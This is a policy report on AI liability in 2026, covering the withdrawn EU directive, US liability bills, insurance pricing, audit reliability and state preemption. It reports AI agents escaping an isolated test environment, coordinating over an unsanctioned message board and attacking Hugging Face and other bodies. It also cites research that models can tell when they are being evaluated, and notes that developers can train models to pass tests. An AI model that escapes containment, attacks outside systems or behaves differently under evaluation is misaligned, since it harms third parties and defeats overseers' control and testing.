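Critics of the AI Liability Directive's withdrawal argue that companies and victims now face a patchwork of rules. Fault-based claims over AI fall back on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, had wanted to bring 27 national liability laws closer together, according to Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, an opinion piece in The Parliament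 Magazine, calls the result "legal roulette" and argues that AI's opacity makes responsibility hard to establish without tools such as disclosure duties.

The point about opacity is stronger than the one about harmonisation, because the proposal would have aligned some rules on evidence but let each country keep its own definitions of fault and recoverable loss.

Others thought the proposal was too weak to help much. A July 2025 study for the legal affairs committee found that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a dedicated strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. In 2020, Parliament had similarly asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems.

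This criticism is persuasive in the applicant's case. The applicant could have used the presumption only after showing that the vendor was careless, which is hard when nobody agrees on what a careful vendor does. Disclosure would have been more valuable, because the applicant currently has little chance of seeing the vendor's records.

### The parliamentary debate of October 2026

AI agents broke into outside organisations, including Hugging Face, during testing, which revived the argument over liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the growing dispute over who is responsible when a system causes harm before its commercial release. On 22 October the European Parliament debated global AI governance, and much of the debate concerned the abandoned directive.

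The Socialists want the Commission to bring back the AI Liability Directive (S&D Group, *S&Ds on AI governance*, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). She said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable.

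The Product Liability Directive has a gap for harm caused during testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (used it commercially in the EU for the first time). If an unreleased agent escaped from a test in California and destroyed a French family's files, the developer could argue that it had never supplied the agent to anyone or used it commercially in the EU. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive in any case, because it is a company.

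Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act's 2026 amendment, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese competitors. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal, saying that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Voss, who belongs to the same political group as Kokalari, instead called for an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

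Kokalari's side has a reasonable case for waiting, because parts of the AI Act and all of the new product liability rules have yet to take effect, and nobody knows how many victims they will leave without a remedy. But the AI Act works mainly through compliance duties and fines, and as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told Soares's publication, fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Waiting also won't fix the testing gap, which comes from the wording of the product liability directive. A short law on harm during testing would be easier to justify now than reviving the whole 2022 proposal.

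### How the United Kingdom differs

Northern Ireland, though outside the EU, must also implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which follows the 1985 directive. The Act imposes strict liability for defective products but does not mention AI or expressly define stand-alone software as a product.

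A gardener in Liverpool could still claim under the 1987 Act, because a mower is clearly a product, whatever software it runs. She would have to prove the defect and its link to her injury without the directive's new presumptions, and the manufacturer could use the state-of-the-art defence. Someone injured by a stand-alone app would first have to persuade a court that the Act applied. The applicant and the customer would rely on equality, data protection, negligence and contract law, much as they would in the EU. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability in 2025.

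## Contracts, insurance and proposed liability rules

Companies that build and use AI cannot wait for courts to decide who pays when it causes harm, so they divide possible losses among themselves by contract and try to insure the rest. US legislators have proposed several new liability rules, some after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026.

### How contracts move a loss

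A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from another, often to a year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a disclaimer denies responsibility for certain losses.

In the pharmacy example described earlier, a software company built the chatbot on a large developer's model. Suppose the patient's injuries are permanent and a court orders the pharmacy to pay $900,000. The court considers the developer 50% responsible, the software company 30% and the pharmacy 20%. The software company has promised to indemnify the pharmacy for up to $250,000, and the pharmacy has agreed not to claim against anyone else. The software company's contract with the developer caps the developer's liability at last year's fees of $40,000.

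| | Share by responsibility | Cost under the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $450,000 | $40,000 |
| Software company | $270,000 | $210,000 |
| Pharmacy | $180,000 | $650,000 |

The pharmacy pays the most, although it is the least responsible of the companies. An indemnity can also protect the developer. If the patient sued the developer instead, and the software company had promised to indemnify the developer in full, the developer could recover the $900,000. But if the software company had only $300,000, the developer would bear the other $600,000.

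The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, says developers routinely use business contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. This is most likely when a small company accepts a developer's standard terms, because a large hospital group or bank has more power to negotiate. Since 2023, several large developers have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims, but rarely against claims for physical harm.

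### Banks and their customers' AI agents

Consumers face similar terms when they let an AI agent handle their money. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank also warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. Citi and Bank of America had issued similar warnings by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

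Suppose an American customer's AI agent pays $1,200 from a bank account for ten hotel nights instead of $120 for one. The bank does not reimburse the extra $1,080. If the agent's supplier caps its liability at the customer's annual subscription fee of $240, the customer loses at least $840 unless the hotel gives a refund.

The banks' position partly follows existing law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem promptly, and a bank's terms cannot waive that protection. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and had not yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Congress wrote this rule in 1978 for human helpers, and a court would have to decide how it applies to software. The rule fits an agent's own mistake fairly well, but much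 less well if a criminal steals the login details from the agent's supplier, because the customer never gave the criminal access.

### Losses that contracts cannot shift

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is not bound by the terms its owner accepted, nor is the pharmacy's patient bound by the liability cap the developer and the software company agreed to.

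Even an agreement with the injured person often fails to limit a company's liability. US sales law presumes that a clause limiting damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, although the patient would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as goods. Courts also generally refuse to enforce clauses that excuse deliberate or grossly careless conduct. In the EU, as ActuIA notes, a company that sells an agent under its own brand cannot use a contract clause to avoid liability to someone injured by its defective product. Colorado's new law, described earlier, similarly stops vendors and employers from using indemnities to escape responsibility for discrimination.

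### Why insurers find AI hard to price

AI insurers lack the decades of claims records that car insurers can draw on. Suppose an insurer has covered 1,000 medical chatbots for a year without a claim. The true annual claim rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. If each claim costs $1 million, the fair price of a one-year policy before expenses could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $3,000. If the model changed during the year, even that evidence would be unreliable.

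Insurers face a more serious problem when many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the businesses fail independently, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If they all use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but a $20 million reserve would cover only 2% of that loss.

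Unclear legal duties add to insurers' uncertainty. The same dangerous answer from a chatbot might cost an insurer nothing if a court requires proof of carelessness, but $900,000 if the court applies strict liability. More testing could improve estimates of how often chatbots give dangerous answers, but it cannot help insurers predict which rule a court will choose.

### Exclusions, specialist policies and audits

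Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy, worded to exclude almost any claim connected with AI. A pharmacy whose policy contained such an exclusion would have to pay the $650,000 itself.

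Specialist cover has grown at the same time. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling AI liability policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It assesses a model before insuring it, and its original policy paid out when performance fell below the assessed level. A drop in a chatbot's correct answers from 95% to 85% could therefore trigger a payment, but a low rate of dangerous advice that had not changed since the policy began might not, so buyers need to check the conditions for payment as well as the coverage limit.

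The AI Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, links insurance most directly to auditing. It combines cover for AI agents with certification against its own standard, AIUC-1, so clients with better test results can get better terms. The audit therefore has financial consequences, but the company has an interest in both the standard and the policies. Ordinary liability insurers do not appear to require an independent AI audit, and many would struggle to name one they would accept.

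Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the AI Underwriting Company, proposes in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that the largest AI developers form a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders. The insurer would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool safety research. Each developer would have a reason to object to a rival's carelessness because it would help pay for any resulting accident. US nuclear operators already share some property losses through a mutual. However, an AI mutual would have only a few large members, and a fault they shared might bankrupt it. Members could also agree on lenient standards to keep their costs down.

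### Who answers for the 2026 test incidents?

Contracts and insurance would do little to help a stranger harmed by an AI agent that escapes from a test. On 21 July, OpenAI reported that its agents had left a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

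*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited further attacks on three US government bodies, the Australian government, companies and universities. The hearing also covered an attacker who had used a model to get into a water utility's control network. That case is legally simpler because a human intended the break-in.

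The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told an agent to attack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under existing law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil claims. Ohm told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could apply, but also wanted Congress to impose strict liability on developers (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

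A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI was careless in isolating its tests and that this carelessness caused the break-in. Even then, it might not recover what it spent on investigation and repairs, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 9 October, the administration's SI Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but such a warning does not give victims a claim for damages. Relying on lawsuits would be more convincing if existing law clearly made creators liable for what their agents do.

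### What the proposed laws would change

The main proposals differ most in what an injured person would have to show.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | Main defence | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; sometimes deployer | A design defect, poor warning, broken promise or unreasonably dangerous product | Someone else substantially modified the system | Introduced September 2025; referred to a Senate committee |
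| Senator Blackburn's draft | Developer and deployer | Failure to guard against foreseeable harm | Reasonable care | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Inadequate safeguards against hacking, or knowingly reckless operation | Reasonable safeguards | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm caused by the developer's AI | Reasonable care would not be enough | Draft, October 2026 |
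| Florida attorney general's proposal | Chatbot company | The chatbot took part in a crime | Unclear | Call for legislation |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers | The model caused catastrophic harm | Very limited; care is no defence | Model text, July 2026 |

None appears to have become law. Any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

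The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that has divided courts. Leake & Andersson explain that a court could infer a design defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. That would help the pharmacy's patient, who cannot examine the model. A developer could also be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it had exercised "all possible care".

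The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The deployer could also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The pharmacy could therefore pay for a foreign developer's mistake and be left with an indemnity claim it could not collect. The bill would make unreasonable contractual limits on liability unenforceable, including the $40,000 cap if a court considered it unreasonable. It would also apply to new lawsuits over past harm, which would make existing insurance policies even harder to price.

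Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft on 18 March, according to Stone, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg. It would write a negligence duty into federal law, let individuals sue, and make developers and deployers share liability. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the draft would also repeal Section 230 after two years and weaken developers' contractual waivers. Manatt considered it unlikely to advance in its current form. Blackburn's draft would benefit most from better testing standards, because a jury would still have to decide what reasonable care means.

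The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking law in direct response to the test incidents. According to 葉, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Hawley had said the plan would punish "reckless" design, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. The lower standard is easier to justify for compensation than for prison sentences, especially while nobody agrees on what reasonable safeguards are. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but the senators described it as "announced" in their own release, which Targeted News Service carried on 1 October.

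Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hugging Face would therefore not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

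Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The proposal's scope would depend largely on whether "participate" covers vague answers as well as detailed help.

Unlike the other proposals, Sam Altman's suggested framework does not specify who pays for harm. In a speech on 15 September, Altman called some accidents unavoidable and proposed reporting and investigating them as aviation authorities do, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and victims can still sue, although US law keeps the investigators' official report out of the trial. Copying only the investigations would help prevent future AI accidents but would not compensate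 victims.

### Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would hold developers of the most powerful models liable in the same way as people who blast or store explosives, but only when a model causes a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, and a developer could not argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own".

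The bill sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, either from one event or in total over any 12 months. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall well short. Because the bill allows a 12-month total, claimants might try to add together deaths linked to one chatbot. The threshold also means that a family's claim could depend on whether a disaster killed 99 people or 100.

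Only frontier developers would be liable, and contracts requiring deployers or ordinary users to indemnify them would be void. A developer that released its model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had altered the model. This rule is demanding because the developer cannot recall the weights or update every copy.

### Protection for audited developers

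Some proposals would instead protect developers in exchange for outside scrutiny. The first version of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury and property damage claims if an approved private body had certified their model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, offered protection to developers who published technical information about AI that professionals such as doctors use. It did not require an audit. The federal draft of June 2026 mentioned earlier would protect the auditors themselves.

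This kind of protection would make audits worth paying for and make the risk easier for insurers to price. But if the pharmacy and the companies behind its chatbot all had a complete defence, the patient would bear the $900,000 loss, even if the audit was superficial. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient auditor. It would be safer for courts to presume reasonable care only for the risks the auditor had tested, and to let the patient rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer had withheld results.

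### Would more liability make AI safer?

Supporters argue that companies take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue. Strict liability is particularly useful while standards are immature because it can give companies a reason to take precautions even if no court or standards body has worked out what a careful company should do. In the earlier example, pharmacists' checks cost $200,000 a year and prevented $500,000 of harm, so a company that had to pay for every injury would save $300,000 by introducing them.

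Opponents worry that the proposed liability rules would keep useful products from being released. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy, and most Republicans at the Senate hearing stressed competition with China. Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea* (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to run the application itself.

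The objection is strongest for free models. Suppose one saves its users $5 million a year and causes $2 million of harm to other people. The benefits exceed the harm, but its developer earns nothing and would owe $2 million. A commercial developer could raise its price to cover the claims.

Kahn also cautions that strict liability might not work, partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer with $2 billion in assets would lose the same amount in a $2 billion disaster as in a $50 billion one, so the threat of damages does little to discourage the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers were willing to sell enough of it.

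In the 1980s, lawsuits helped drive manufacturers out of the US childhood vaccine market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates people for certain injuries without proof of fault. A similar fund for AI would pay victims sooner and limit developers' exposure, but a flat tax would charge careful and careless companies the same. To reward safer systems, the fund would have to vary the charge by risk, which requires reliable measurements that insurers lack.

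## Why the standards have not settled

Insurers struggle to price AI partly because nobody measures its failures reliably. Poor measurement may also explain why audit and fairness standards remain so loose. Other possible causes are the companies that write the standards, the fight between the federal government and the states over who may regulate AI, and the youth of the field. These explanations lead to different predictions, so each can be tested against the record.

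### Are the measurements too poor?

If poor measurement is the main obstacle, standards should be firmest where measuring is easy and loosest where it is hard.

There is good evidence that many AI tests do not measure what they are meant to. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare language models. They found recurring weaknesses in the definitions of the abilities being tested, the choice of tasks to represent them and the scoring of answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review covered academic benchmarks, not commercial audits, but auditors of general-purpose models are likely to draw on similar tests.

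A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one test conversation and one real one, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This gives an auditor a reason to doubt good results, although recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it.

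Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity (the test measures the property it is named after) and ecological validity (the result holds in real use). Suppose pharmacists write 1,000 clear questions for the pharmacy chatbot described earlier, and it gives two dangerous answers. Real patients leave out their dose or misspell the drug, and the chatbot gives them nine dangerous answers per 1,000. The pharmacists' test has poor ecological validity, and adding 10,000 more questions of the same kind would not fix that.

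Larger samples make audit results more repeatable. Suppose a contract allows five dangerous answers per 1,000 and the chatbot's true rate is seven. If two auditors each run 1,000 realistic conversations, there is about a 42% chance that one will pass the chatbot and the other will fail it. With 10,000 conversations each, the chance falls below 2%. Some of the disagreement between auditors could therefore be removed by paying for larger samples, without any new science.

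Secrecy makes audits harder to repeat. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI rely on public information, which rarely reveals the exact test conditions or whether someone softened or withheld bad results. Model updates can also make an audit out of date within weeks and leave a second auditor testing a different model.

Poor measurement is a good explanation for why standards for the most capable models have not settled, but a bad one for hiring tools. An impact ratio takes one division to calculate, yet New York City sets no minimum ratio, and US courts can disregard the four-fifths rule. This is partly because people disagree about which measure is fair, and better tests will not settle that. Poor measurement is also a much weaker explanation for missing rules for auditors than for missing pass marks, because deciding who may audit a company and how to pay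 them does not require better tests. Yet the White House accord of September 2026 left auditors' independence undefined.

### Who writes the standards?

Companies that dominate a standards committee could write lenient rules or put off writing any. If this is the main obstacle, we would expect the committee to have many members from industry, outsiders to have trouble finding out what each member wants, and the standards to be weak or late.

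In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the 143 members it counted on JTC 21, the European drafting committee, worked for companies or consultancies. That does not prove that industry controls the committee, because companies employ many of the people who understand the technology and do not all want the same thing. A firm that sells AI tests, for example, would profit from strict testing rules.

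In May 2025 the group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. In August the Commission answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September. The group wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests on the committee.

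The complaint rests on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to their text. The group argues that if standards are law, people should be able to see who writes them.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail. Seven of its officials sit on JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the Act. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they have included smaller companies and groups representing society. If a cited standard proves inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

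But the Commission also called standard-setting private and "market driven", and said it could not interfere in technical content that met the legal requirements. CEN and CENELEC defended their shortcut for late drafts by pointing out that every draft must still go through a public enquiry.

These safeguards are better at catching a clause that contradicts the Act than one that subtly favours certain companies. The acceptable error rate for a hiring tool is a technical matter, but it also determines how many good applicants lose a job. If the Commission doesn't know whom the experts work for, it cannot easily tell whether the people who proposed the rate would profit from it. A public enquiry lets charities comment on the finished draft, but few can pay someone to attend the years of meetings where experts settle the important questions. The Ombudsman's inquiry led her to ask the Commission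 for more transparency.

The committee's make-up better explains what the standards may contain than why they are late. Some companies gained from the delay, which postponed their duties under the AI Act, but there is no public evidence that anyone stalled the work on purpose. The committee blamed practical difficulties. A small group with similar interests can also move quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, expected to launch their own standards authority within months of confirming the plan. Bringing more charities, unions and small firms into JTC 21 would make its standards easier to accept, but would probably delay them further.

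### The fight over state AI laws

US federal law can override, or preempt, state law. If uncertainty about which government has authority is the main obstacle, companies are likely to hesitate before committing to any state's rules, and standards are likely to settle sooner where a single legislature has undisputed authority.

The current dispute began in mid-2025, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. By November, Republicans were circulating similar language, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

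On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also told the Commerce Department to list those laws and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal consumer law overrides them. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department met the order's deadlines. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, adds that lawsuits can attack only one law at a time and that the government has to prove each one unlawful. The task force helped stop Colorado's first AI Act, which the state then replaced, but a private company had brought that case.

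On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have enforced general laws and rules on how people sell or use AI.

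Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The line between developing AI and using it is also hard to draw. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the example of a chatbot law that requires changes to a model's training or testing before release. The law protects users, but a company could argue that it regulates development.

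On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no three-year limit. It says the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models as the bill's targets. Those laws already exist, so companies and states could argue over what "new" means.

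| Proposal | What states could not do | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Enforce most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, at first for ten years | Removed from the budget bill, July 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Introduced July 2026 |
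| FRONTIER Act, revised | Apply rules on those subjects that protect people less than the federal ones | Outline, November 2026 |

Trahan published an outline of the revised version on 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. It would make the bill's rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January unless it passes first. The FTC has proposed a policy statement that laws like Colorado's original Act may conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group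 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The new Congress is unlikely to end the argument soon. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat running for Senate majority leader, wants compulsory independent evaluations of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Trump can veto strict rules, and a Democratic majority has little reason to give him broad preemption. A federal floor would also create disputes. For example, federal law might require reports within 15 days of any serious loss of control, while a state requires them within 72 hours but only if someone is hurt. Each rule would protect people better in some cases, and a court would have to decide whether the state's rule survives.

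The industry argues for a single rulebook because 50 sets of rules cost too much. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preempting state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. The bill count is reasonable evidence that companies face a lot of legal uncertainty. The $600 billion estimate is much weaker evidence, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

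Uncertainty over who has authority gives a developer some reason to delay preparing for Illinois's audits, which start in 2028. But it cannot be the main reason standards remain unsettled, because the EU has a single AI Act and its standards are late too. It also explains little about hiring tools, because New York City's law governs employers that use AI, so neither of Obernolte and Trahan's proposals would have affected it.

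A single federal authority would still have to solve the measurement problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that its expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. One verifier might give great weight to faster drug discovery and another to a small chance of a pandemic, and the Act's summary doesn't give them a common scale for comparing the two. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers and the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.

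### Is AI simply too new?

If AI's youth is the explanation, its standards should mature at roughly the pace of earlier fields. Boilers and financial auditing both took decades.

In 1865 boilers exploded on the steamboat *Sultana*, and more than 1,000 people died. A year later, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began to insure boilers and inspect the ones it covered. But the United States still had no widely accepted rules for building them in 1905, when a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then had to satisfy different rules in different states, so they had a strong reason to want a common code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and issued its first code in 1915.

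British law first required companies to have their accounts audited in 1844, dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it for companies generally in 1900. In the United States, Congress made audits compulsory for many public companies in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash, but auditors still had no agreed duty to check that a company's inventory existed. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, had about $19 million in fictitious assets. Within a year the profession told auditors to observe inventory counts and confirm debts with the customers who owed them. It approved general auditing standards in 1948. Congress did not create a public overseer for auditors until 2002, after the collapse of Enron.

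AI is not late by these timetables, since ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and New York City began enforcing its audit law that year. But standards in both earlier fields took more than time to settle. Disasters made the old practice indefensible, governments made inspections or audits compulsory, and insurers or investors had money at stake. The boiler code also weakens the argument that different state laws prevent a national standard, because states could adopt the code once engineers had written a good one, and Congress did not have to override them.

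The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026 may have a similar effect. Within months it prompted Senate hearings and new liability bills. But the attack killed nobody, and the companies' first response was a voluntary accord.

The comparison with boilers fails because the reliability of an AI system is harder to measure than the strength of steel plate, the system can learn new behaviour after installation, and its failures can be harder to notice than an explosion. A qualified applicant who never gets an interview, for example, may not know that software was involved. Financial auditing is a closer comparison, because auditors judge a whole organisation and their clients may try to deceive them. But missing money usually comes to light when a company cannot pay its debts, whereas if a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, the errors may never be discovered. AI does have one advantage over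 both fields, because standards bodies, accreditation and certification already exist.

### The case for waiting

Loose standards may also be the right policy for now. Companies build software, contracts and records around whatever measure a rule specifies, and then have good reason to resist a better one. Employers still apply the four-fifths rule almost 50 years after it was adopted, although it works poorly for small groups, and New York City has kept its median method since 2023 despite the evidence against it.

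Making a poor test the standard could do more damage for AI than for boilers, because a developer can train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. Legal definitions can also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Trahan's July summary, officials could raise that threshold, but the summary lists no power to lower it. If officials could not lower it and developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

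The argument for waiting to set pass marks is strong for the most capable models. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect, and a developer can replace a model several times in a year. A numerical limit on dangerous answers about biology could be obsolete before it took effect.

The argument is much weaker for rules that do not depend on a particular measure. If employers have to publish how many people from each group applied and how many the tool selected, those counts will stay useful even if researchers later prefer a different way of comparing them. Early rules on auditors' independence and record-keeping also carry little risk of locking in a bad test.

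Waiting also harms people other than those who decide to wait. While legislators look for a better measure, the hiring vendor can keep selling a tool that is hardly better than chance and wrongly rejects applicants. The histories of boilers and auditing suggest that legal requirements often have to come before good standards. Massachusetts regulated boilers before engineers agreed on a national code, and US companies had to have audits for more than a decade before the profession approved general standards for them.

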